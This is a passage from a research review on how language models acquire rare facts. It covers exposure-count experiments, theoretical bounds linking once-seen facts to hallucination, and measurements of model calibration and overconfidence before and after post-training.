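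| Training text | Exposures per person | Bits per parameter | People it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 1,000 | 2 | 3.8 million |
| Biographies only | 100 | 1 | 1.9 million |
| One-eighth biographies | 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.4 million |
| One-eighth biographies | 300 | 0.33 | 600,000 |
| One-eighth biographies | 100 | 0.05 | 86,000 |

Reducing exposures from 1,000 to 100 halves capacity in clean text but lowers it by about 94% in mixed text. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage, much like a web address that identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the capacity loss from twentyfold to twofold.

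*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025) still uses this test, comparing model designs at 100 exposures because their differences shrink with longer training.

### What a single exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training partly trained versions of the language model OLMo, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on its usual text. They added passages about fictional things, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, with the repeats either word for word or paraphrased. At each step they measured the log probability of the correct ending to test sentences about the passages.

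The log probability jumped after every exposure and then slipped back. Repeated exposures added up because each gain built on what remained of the earlier ones. The larger model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. But a version that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion, so models don't seem to get better at picking up facts as training goes on.

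Between steps t₁ and t₂ after the last exposure, the share of the gain that the model loses is roughly

a × log(t₂ / t₁).

The model thus loses as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens, the constant a was 0.25 for passages repeated word for word and 0.21 for paraphrased ones, when the test used a sentence from the original passage. Exact repeats gave a bigger immediate gain, but it faded faster, and by the end the two methods gave similar results.

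Chang and colleagues derive a "learnability threshold" from this formula. They hypothesize that if the next mention of a fact comes only after the gain from the previous one has disappeared, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. This hypothesis depends heavily on the shape of the decay curve. They call the decay a power law, but their formula is logarithmic, so it reaches zero at some point, which a true power law never does. They estimated that point by extending the fitted line. A very slow decay that never reaches zero might fit the data about as well, and then rare facts would be hard to learn but not impossible.

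### The plateau before recall

Chang and colleagues started with OLMo, which had already learned how to recall facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, instead trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, and tested them on each person's facts in wordings they hadn't seen for that person.

The models quickly learned the overall distribution of birthplaces, universities and other attributes. Their scores then stopped improving for a long time, at the level expected from knowing that distribution but nothing about any individual. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The models began to recall individual facts only after the plateau ended.

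During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer goes. To test whether this caused the plateau, the researchers trained a new model using attention patterns from one that had already passed its plateau. The new model had no plateau. Seeing a fact early in training therefore teaches a model much less than seeing it later.

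Uneven data shortened the plateau, because a model can learn these patterns from people it sees often and then apply them to everyone else. This probably explains part of the celebrity effect. Common facts help a model learn rare ones only up to a point, because repeating facts about a few people too often leads to overfitting and leaves fewer exposures for the rest.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on 16,000 people who had never appeared in training. The best a model can do for these people is spread its probability over all the possible answers. But shortly after the plateau ended, as the models began to learn facts about the people in training, they also began to give confident wrong answers about the people absent from it.

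However, the models were less confident about people who weren't in their training data than about people who were. On average, the most likely answer token had a lower probability, and the rest of the probability was more spread out. This gap is an average over groups, and distinguishing seen people from unseen ones is easier than distinguishing common from rare. The researchers call this part of the work preliminary and suggest the gap may narrow when a model of the same size has to store facts about more people.

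### Rare facts in a sea of web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained models with 70 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text and began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, was near zero at 30% but reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

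When biographies made up 20% of the training text, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times longer, until it had seen each person about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero.

A higher rate of exposure may explain why Lu and Zhang's even smaller model learned most facts within 100 exposures. In their billion tokens, 100 exposures is one every 10 million tokens, while 3,000 exposures in Gu and colleagues' 512 billion tokens is one every 170 million. Each person appeared 30 times as often in Gu and colleagues' data overall, but 17 times less often per token. Their model also had 16 times as many people to learn. This rough comparison suggests that the rate of exposure matters more than the total.

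Forgetting between exposures could explain this. Gu and colleagues instead propose that a model with limited capacity minimizes its prediction error by storing whatever lowers it most per bit. Suppose a bit used for the biographies lowers the average error by 1 unit and a bit used for web text lowers it by 3. The best model then stores no biographies, even if they would easily fit. As the model grows, the useful patterns in web text run out, so each additional bit used for web text lowers the error by less. Once that reduction drops below 1 unit, the biographies become worth storing, all at about the same point because they are equally common.

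From this they derive a threshold frequency for a single fact,

f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1),

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how fast the error on web text falls as models grow. They measured α at about 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. In a separate experiment with people of different frequencies, they found 1.15. With that exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

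Under the theory, throwing away biographies should also help, since the remaining ones appear more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model. Accuracy was 24% when they kept a quarter of the biographies, 37% when they kept half and 40% when they kept 56%, but it dropped back to near zero when they kept 62.5%. This sudden drop is hard to explain if knowledge simply fades as exposures decrease.

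Their evidence from real models is weaker. They measured the popularity above which models reach 60% accuracy on PopQA. Within a model family, this threshold generally falls in a straight line on logarithmic scales as models grow. This supports the link between size and frequency, but it doesn't show that accuracy jumps abruptly, because a gradual rise would also cross 60% at some point.

### Sharp thresholds and smooth averages

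As facts get rarer, a model's average accuracy can fall smoothly even if its accuracy on each fact changes abruptly. Suppose a model gets each fact wrong below some number of exposures and right from there on. If that number varies between facts, fewer facts will reach it as exposures decrease, so average accuracy will fall gradually.

| Exposures | Facts whose threshold is exactly here | Accuracy over all facts |
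|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 20% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 70% |
| 300 | 20% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100% |

The last column rises gradually in an S-shaped curve, like the sigmoid that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references, even though each fact switches abruptly from wrong to right. Thresholds should vary in real text, because facts differ in how many wordings they have, how familiar their subjects are and how hard they are to learn. Gu and colleagues expect the abrupt changes to be less visible in mixed real data, for a similar reason.

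A model's answer can also change abruptly while the probability of the correct answer rises gradually, as that probability did in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a wrong town stays at a probability of 30%, while the right town reaches 10%, 20%, 28% and 35% after four successive exposures. A model that always gives its most likely answer will be wrong after the first three exposures and right after the fourth. This can't fully explain the jumps that Gu and colleagues found, because they appeared in the prediction loss as well as in accuracy.

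So "knowledge degrades smoothly" describes test averages better than single answers. If accuracy is 30% at some frequency, the model may answer reliably on three facts in ten and have learned nothing about the other seven. A confidence score based only on frequency would give all ten 30%, so it would be calibrated but wouldn't separate the facts the model learned from the ones it didn't.

### Training against likely falsehoods

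If common facts crowd out rare ones, training could try to make the wrong answers less likely. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training text that mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times more often than Brand B's blue ones. A model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand.

The researchers first ask a model many questions of one type and collect its 50 most likely answers to each. For every training question, they pair the true answer with five of the wrong answers that come up most often. They then train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of one answer relative to another, and with ordinary next-token training on the true answer. Despite the method's name, they apply it to models that have already finished their main pretraining.

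PopQA accuracy rose a lot, and most of all in the largest model.

| Model | Before | Next-token training only | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16% | 39% | 49% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | not reported | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 13% | 50% |

For the two smaller Qwen models, about two-thirds of the gain came from ordinary training on the answers. DPO alone made them worse than before, at 10% and 13%. Training a model against false answers seems to help only when it is also learning the correct ones. The method also worked on two other sets of questions. Gains were smaller on EntityQuestions, where the 4-billion-parameter model went from 16% to 28%.

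The bigger problem is that most of the test answers were almost certainly in the training data, because Liu and colleagues trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions, nearly the whole set, repeated three times. The results show that the method is good at putting chosen facts into a model. This is useful, since Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damages a model's stored facts about old ones. But it isn't evidence that a model hallucinates less about rare facts that weren't chosen.

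The 4-billion-parameter model's scores fell on four of five general tests, including from 72% to 66% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, although Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in its other abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning did far worse, cutting the model's score on school mathematics problems from 84% to below 1%.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used very small models. Lu and Zhang's had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the largest in Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments had half a billion. Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion. Even these are far smaller than the largest open models, which have more than a trillion parameters.

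The exposure counts almost certainly don't carry over to other models and training mixtures. The range of 10 to 100 exposures comes from one small model trained on one mixture. By Gu and colleagues' formula, a model a hundred times larger should be able to learn facts about 200 times rarer, but nobody has tested the formula at that scale.

Invented facts, such as a random birthday, are also unrelated to anything else, while a real town hall's opening date may fit with the town's history, its architecture and the dates of neighbouring buildings. These connections could make real facts easier to learn, or easier to get wrong in a plausible way. The tests are also easier than real use, because Lu and Zhang asked for each fact using a sentence pattern from training and didn't try paraphrases.

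The causal claim seems much safer because it doesn't depend on any particular number. More exposures raised recall in every kind of controlled experiment here, except where the facts were too diluted to be learned at all. The large models in the counting studies show the same trend.

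## Mathematical arguments for errors on rare facts

The exposure counts in these experiments depend on the model and the training mixture, but some mathematical results about rare facts don't, because they hold for any method of learning from text. These results start from the question of how much a finite sample has missed.

### The Good-Turing estimate

While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be something new. It is roughly the share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once.

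Suppose someone reads random web pages and notes the first ten mentions of anyone's birthday. Einstein comes up three times, Marie Curie and Charles Darwin twice each, and a baker, a nurse and a bus driver once each. Three of the ten mentions are of people who come up only once, so the chance that the next mention is of someone new is about 3/10.

To see why, we can pick one of the ten mentions at random and treat it as the next observation. It is new compared with the other nine only if it is the baker's, the nurse's or the driver's, which has a probability of 3/10.

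The estimate is a share of mentions rather than people, so it is 30% even though half of the six people come up only once. The difference can be much larger. In the earlier made-up example, where the fact at rank r appears 1,000,000 / r times (rounded down), half of the million facts appear once, but they account for less than 4% of the mentions.

### The 2023 bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. They assume that the training text consists of n documents drawn independently from some source, each containing at most one fact, and all of them true. The facts are arbitrary, like their example of a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They also assume that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that the training text gives no hint about which unseen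 statements are true. Then, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible false statements) − 7 / √n

The once-seen share is the Good-Turing estimate. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies of statements in the source. The third term is tiny when there are enough possible falsehoods. The last term mostly allows for error in the Good-Turing estimate. It is over 2 for ten documents, which makes the bound useless, but 0.007 for a million documents.

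If 30% of new text will state facts that weren't in a model's training data, a model that predicts text well has to reserve about 30% of its probability for statements that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and most are false, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to false statements. This does no harm while the model is only predicting text, but it leads to hallucinations when the model generates text.

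No general bound can be much higher than this one. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that memorises every fact in its training text and outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the once-seen share. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than that share.

This program never makes a mistake about a fact it has seen, even once. The errors in the theorem concern facts missing from the training text, and the facts seen once only help to estimate how much is missing. Lu and Zhang's model had trouble with facts it had seen several times, which is a separate problem that should push real error rates above the bound.

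### "Is this response valid?"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to other kinds of error and to question-answering models that may reply "I don't know". *Nature* published their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. Their main idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so a model that can't tell valid statements from errors will generate errors.

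They imagine a test made up of plausible statements. Half of them are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked evenly at random. For each statement, the question is whether it is valid. Any language model can take this test, by counting a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, 1/|E|. Theorem 1 in the *Nature* version is

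err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong.
- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in them.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Let T be the set of all statements above the threshold. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where p̂(T) is the total probability that the model gives to T, and p(T) is the total probability of T in the source of the training text.

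The proof covers the two ways of failing the test separately, and the first is accepting an error. The model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, and that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The second is to reject a valid statement. Suppose valid statements below the threshold make up 40% of the source text, and therefore 20% of the test. If δ is small, the model also assigns about 40% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that 40%, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors, which again makes err about twice err_iiv.

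In a hypothetical case, the training text never mentions a certain nurse's birthday, although the text's source always gives the date when it mentions her birthday. A model could give any of 364 wrong dates or one of two valid responses, the right date or "I don't know". The theorem gives very different limits for three imaginary models.

| What the model does | Share of test wrong | δ | Lowest error rate the theorem allows | Actual error rate |
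|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | no limit | 100% |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | no limit | 0% |

The bound is nearly exact for the first model. It places no limit on the other two models, one that is always wrong and one that is never wrong, because both are completely miscalibrated.

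### If 20% of birthdays appear once

Theorem 3 (Theorem 2 in the preprint) brings back the Good-Turing estimate. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and the training text contains either that answer or "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set, which is 364 for birthdays.

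Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The second figure is slightly rounded. With a billion examples, the second and third terms of the bound each subtract about half a percentage point, which leaves 19% minus δ. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts about 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%.

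The 20% is a share of mentions, as in the ten-item example, not a share of people. The error rate likewise applies when each question is asked as often as it comes up in the training text. Einstein's birthday therefore counts many times, and someone who asked only about their neighbours could see an error rate far above 20%.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate. The model memorises the answers in its training data. For every other question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the source text, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all possible answers.

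### Why capitals and spelling escape

The training text repeats country capitals, so hardly any appears exactly once. Their singleton rate is therefore about zero, and Theorem 3 doesn't imply that a model must make errors on them.

Models can avoid spelling errors because spelling follows patterns. A model that has learned how English words look can reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" even if it has never seen that sentence. It therefore does well on the "is it valid?" test, and Theorem 1 gives a limit near zero. The same applies to the teacher's binary conversion and to Kalai and Vempala's example of the inequality 17 < 124398. Perhaps nobody had written that inequality before, but a model that has learned the rule can produce any number of true ones. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic, as opposed to arbitrary.

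A model can still make errors when the lower limit on its error rate is zero, because it may be unable to represent a pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the pronoun is more than two words back. If both versions are equally common, it must get at least half of them wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

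The theorem doesn't explain why models often invent scholarly references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala expected few references to appear only once in the training data, because authors and institutions list their publications in many places. By this argument, models have no statistical reason to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause, which fits the finding by Smith and colleagues that larger models invent fewer references.

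### A guess that reads like a fact

"Calibrated" has a weaker meaning here than readers may expect. The δ in Theorem 1 compares two totals at a single threshold, whereas expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy at every level. A model that has learned no facts and gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of zero. The definition also doesn't cover what a model says about its own certainty.

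Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining should make δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change. This seems plausible, since pretrained models also have fairly good measured calibration, but the argument assumes that training can find such an easy improvement.

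The first model in the table gives each date a probability of 1/365, or about 0.3%. It answers by picking a date at random, writing, for example, "Her birthday is 3 July." That sentence doesn't show that the other 364 dates were equally likely. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. They remark that an answer described as "1/365 certain" would sound unnatural.

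The theorem predicts false statements about facts missing from the training data, but it doesn't predict that they will have high token probability. A calibrated model should give a low probability to any particular answer, and its answers should vary when someone repeats the question, even though their tone stays the same. A model that gives 90% of its probability to one wrong date is badly miscalibrated about that person. If it did this for most people whose dates are missing from the training data, δ would be large and the bound would be weak. High token probability on wrong answers about rare facts therefore needs another explanation, such as imperfect pretraining or the effects of post-training. Zucchet and colleagues saw some of this overconfidence in their small models.

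The theorem also assumes that the model picks answers at random according to its probabilities. A system that always gives the most likely answer could give the same wrong birthday every time, even if the model assigned that date a probability only slightly above 1/365.

### How much the assumptions matter

Assuming that the training text is free of errors probably doesn't weaken the argument. Real text contains many falsehoods that a model can also repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. But they don't prove this, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some features of real text, such as having several facts in one document, might reduce hallucination.

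The assumption that facts are arbitrary matters more. Few facts are as arbitrary as a birthday. Related facts in the training text can make some answers likelier than others, as they may for a town hall's opening date, and a model can then guess right more often than the theorem allows. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day. Their equations allow for some regularity of this kind, but the bound weakens as the regularity increases.

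Theorem 3 also assumes that the model learns the answers only from its training text. It therefore doesn't set a minimum error rate for a system that can search the web, which may find the nurse's birthday on a page that wasn't in the training text. Theorem 1 still holds for such a system because it only relates two error rates of the same system. Search doesn't help if no page gives the date, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of tests then still rewards a guess.

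The easiest way for a model to avoid the errors the theorem predicts is to abstain. "I don't know" is a valid response under the theorem, but a calibrated model says this only about as often as its training text does, and people rarely publish a page to say that they don't know someone's birthday. Adding such statements to the training text would help somewhat, but the model would still guess whenever it predicted that the text would give an answer. To avoid errors, it has to abstain more often than its training text does, which makes it miscalibrated in this sense.

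### Are hallucinations inevitable?

The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests that errors are inevitable, and other researchers and journalists have argued the same. Kalai and Vempala reject that reading in the paper itself. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but not post-training. Their counterexample is a system that answers only what its calculator or its database of questions and answers covers, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use as an assistant. The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show that a broadly useful model can know when to abstain.

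Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the right condition to focus on. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training text. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a calibrated model that is missing many facts must innovate, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. So giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops making new statements. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' point that a model that only repeats error-free training text makes no errors.

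Das and Srivastava also prove that more training text alone can't eliminate hallucination for a model that innovates. Kalai and Vempala's earlier work left this open because, under its weaker set of assumptions, their bound shrinks as the training text grows.

However, the framework defines truth oddly, as the paper explains. A "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could contain, and everything else is a hallucination. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as false. The argument also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so it doesn't apply to a model that uses a learned rule to work out new sums.

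*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a related trade-off. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce some valid ones. A model can therefore avoid errors by saying less, much like the one that always replies "I don't know".

### Testing the bound on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination varies with the once-seen share and miscalibration as the 2023 bound suggests. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 lists of six items about a film: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. It then generated 10,000 more lists, and they counted any that didn't match a real film record as a hallucination.

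Miao and Kearns varied the once-seen share by changing how unevenly the records repeated. As the share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. At a share of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration was at least about 50%. Miscalibration did rise with the share, but they didn't check the inequality itself, so the result supports the direction of the relationship but not the exact bound.

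They then kept the once-seen share fixed and changed only the miscalibration, by counting some of the training records an extra time. Adding 312 records, about 6% of the data in that test, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every record twice had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same. This test provides better evidence than the first, in which the once-seen share and miscalibration changed together.

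They also fine-tuned four small models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies, varying the share that appeared only once from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower shares again led to fewer hallucinations. But the training sets were all the same size, so those with more repetition also contained fewer different people, which probably made them easier to learn.

When 28% of the training facts appeared only once, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate by about 40%. In GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's assistants, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repetition at both stages made no difference in either model family. The theory does not explain why the effects of timing differed. Miao and Kearns suggest that the differences come from how the two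 designs process text.

The 40% figure also applies only to biographies the model wrote freely. A model can improve on that measure by writing more often about the people it knows best. When Miao and Kearns asked the T5 model for particular details, its accuracy stayed about the same after the extra repetition, while ordinary training kept improving it slowly. The method therefore seems not to help someone who wants to know an obscure person's birthday.

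The paper's listed reviewers are "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala. They know the theory very well but have an interest in seeing it confirmed, so a test by an unconnected group would be more convincing.

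## Measured confidence on common and rare facts

A calibrated model that has never seen the nurse's birthday should give every date a low probability. Whether real models come close to this depends on how much post-training they have had and which kind of confidence one measures.

Few studies directly compare a model's confidence on common and rare facts. Most compare confidence with accuracy over a whole test, vary how hard the questions are, or look at how popular the model's answer is. These approaches relate to how common a fact is but don't measure it, so most of the evidence is indirect.

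### Confidence before post-training

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, found early evidence in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model's confidence can reflect its accuracy. They gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each answer letter. In the largest models, these probabilities were close to how often each letter was right, but calibration got worse when they replaced one of the options with "none of the above". They also introduced a method now known as P(True), which asks the model whether a proposed answer to a question is true and takes the probability of "true" as its confidence. This worked fairly well too, especially when the prompt included several of the model's own attempts at the question.

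Two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Expected calibration error was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. GPT-4's confidence varied widely between questions and its accuracy rose with it, so the low error did not come from giving every question the same confidence.

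Confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the model only divides its probability among a few letters. In a free answer, the probability of the right answer is split among many wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore grouped repeated answers by meaning and measured how often they agreed. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, although developers train them only to predict tokens.

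The explanation from Nakkiran and colleagues resembles the argument by Kalai and colleagues that training tends to remove miscalibration that is easy to fix. It applies only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will vary in meaning. The explanation implies that calibration should fail after reinforcement learning, which no longer rewards accurate prediction, and when a model reasons step by step, because it can't predict beforehand which answer its reasoning will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration failed in both cases.

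These results make it unlikely that a base model is equally confident about common and rare facts, since it gets rare facts wrong more often and its probabilities roughly match its accuracy. But none of the three groups sorted questions by how common the facts were, and a model can be well calibrated over a whole test while being overconfident on the rare facts in it.

Models have usually seen far less Thai or Hindi than English, so comparing languages is another way to see how the amount of training text matters. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored the same true and false statements in eight languages. Their score compares the probability a model assigns to a statement after a description of factual statements with the probability it assigns after a description of false ones. A true statement outscored a false one 78% of the time in English, but only 60% in Thai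 and 58% in Hindi.

Yet ECE was lower in Thai and Hindi, at about 0.06, than in English, at 0.16. The Brier scores of about 0.25 in those two languages suggest that nearly every statement received a confidence close to 50%. That keeps ECE low on a test where about half the statements are true, but it doesn't help anyone tell which ones are true.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

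The GPT-4 plots show that calibration got worse during post-training, but not which part of post-training caused this. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU before and after post-training. They ran the post-trained versions twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base models and once in the usual chat format. The table gives the expected calibration error.

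| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training itself caused most of the increase in calibration error, adding 0.13 on average, while the chat format added less than 0.03. The increase was smaller for the larger model in each family. Post-training also made all six models more accurate, even though the probabilities they gave matched their accuracy less closely.

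MMLU contains exam questions and isn't a test of rare facts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions mostly about better-known things. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. In their main comparison of five model pairs with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each base model made 38 to 104 confident errors, and each post-trained version made 560 to 2,061.

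The paper's exact numbers aren't reliable. For the post-trained Qwen3 8B, one table gives 1,768 confident errors and another gives 924 on the same questions. The tables also differ on whether accuracy rose or fell after post-training, but both show that confident errors became much more common.

The paper's most useful results come from Tülu 3, an open project that post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and released a model after each stage. The first two columns of figures are shares of all questions, and the last is calculated from them.

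| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose from 63 to 852, but the final model was also confident far more often when it was right. The last column, the share of confident answers that were wrong, is therefore probably the fairest measure of the change. When the base model gave an answer at least 95% probability, it was wrong about 4% of the time, roughly as often as it should be. At the same confidence level, the final model was wrong 13% of the time, so it was overconfident.

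Huang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the way DPO works. For each pair of answers, the training loss is

−ln σ(β × Δ),

where Δ measures how much further training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and β is a constant. If β × Δ is 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it is 4, the loss is about 0.02. The loss never reaches zero, so training always favours a wider gap, even when the model has no information about which answer is true.

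This can't be the whole explanation, because confident errors had already quadrupled in Tülu 3 before any DPO. Capping the gap also helped little under ordinary conditions. On Mistral 7B, it removed only 2% of confident errors compared with standard DPO after one pass over the training data, though it removed 35% after eight passes. Another cause, according to Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, is that scoring answers simply as right or wrong rewards guessing.

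### How far down the true answer is

When a model gives a wrong answer with 95% probability, the true answer might rank second or much lower. Huang and colleagues checked where it ranked for 500 confident errors in each of two models. They ranked every token in the model's vocabulary by its probability at the start of the answer, then found the rank of the true answer's first token.

| Model | Median rank, PopQA | In the top 100, PopQA | Median rank, TriviaQA | In the top 100, TriviaQA |
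|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42 | 65% | 6 | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 | 81% | 5 | 94% |

The true answer was usually among the leading candidates on TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts. On PopQA it often ranked far lower, and for about a third of Mistral's confident errors it wasn't in the top 100. Taking the model's second choice would therefore rarely fix an error about an obscure subject.

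A rank of 42 is still high in a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the answer. The first token might be a name like "John", which would rank fairly high for any question about a person.

Asking again doesn't expose many of these errors either. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers with moderate randomness, 68% of Mistral's confident errors and 72% of Qwen's persisted. Among the highly confident answers, agreement between samples separated right from wrong barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54. This is partly because they selected answers to which the model gave a very high probability, and such answers nearly always come up again. The result shows that repeated sampling can't correct for an overconfident token probability, but not that sampling is useless on ordinary questions.

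### Stated confidence

Of the measures of a model's confidence, stated confidence seems to vary least with what the model knows. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to recommend films, toys and local businesses. Each prompt listed a user's 30 most recent choices, and the model returned ten recommendations, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. Ravikumar then checked whether the items were in the catalogue.

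Depending on the model, 97% to 99% of the film recommendations were correct, but only 39% to 51% of the toy recommendations were. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 in all twelve combinations of model and catalogue, and it depended more on the model than on the catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 73 and Mistral Large about 85, whatever they were recommending. As a result, all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

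He also split users by the popularity of an item they later chose, which the prompt left out. For toys, the share of Mistral Large's recommendations that were in the catalogue fell from 52% for users with more popular tastes to 28% for users with less popular tastes. Claude's share fell from 50% to 40%. Confidence hardly changed for either model, which is the most direct evidence here that stated confidence stays flat as things get rarer. Discarding the least confident recommendations lowered the share of items missing from the catalogue by only 1.65 percentage points at most.

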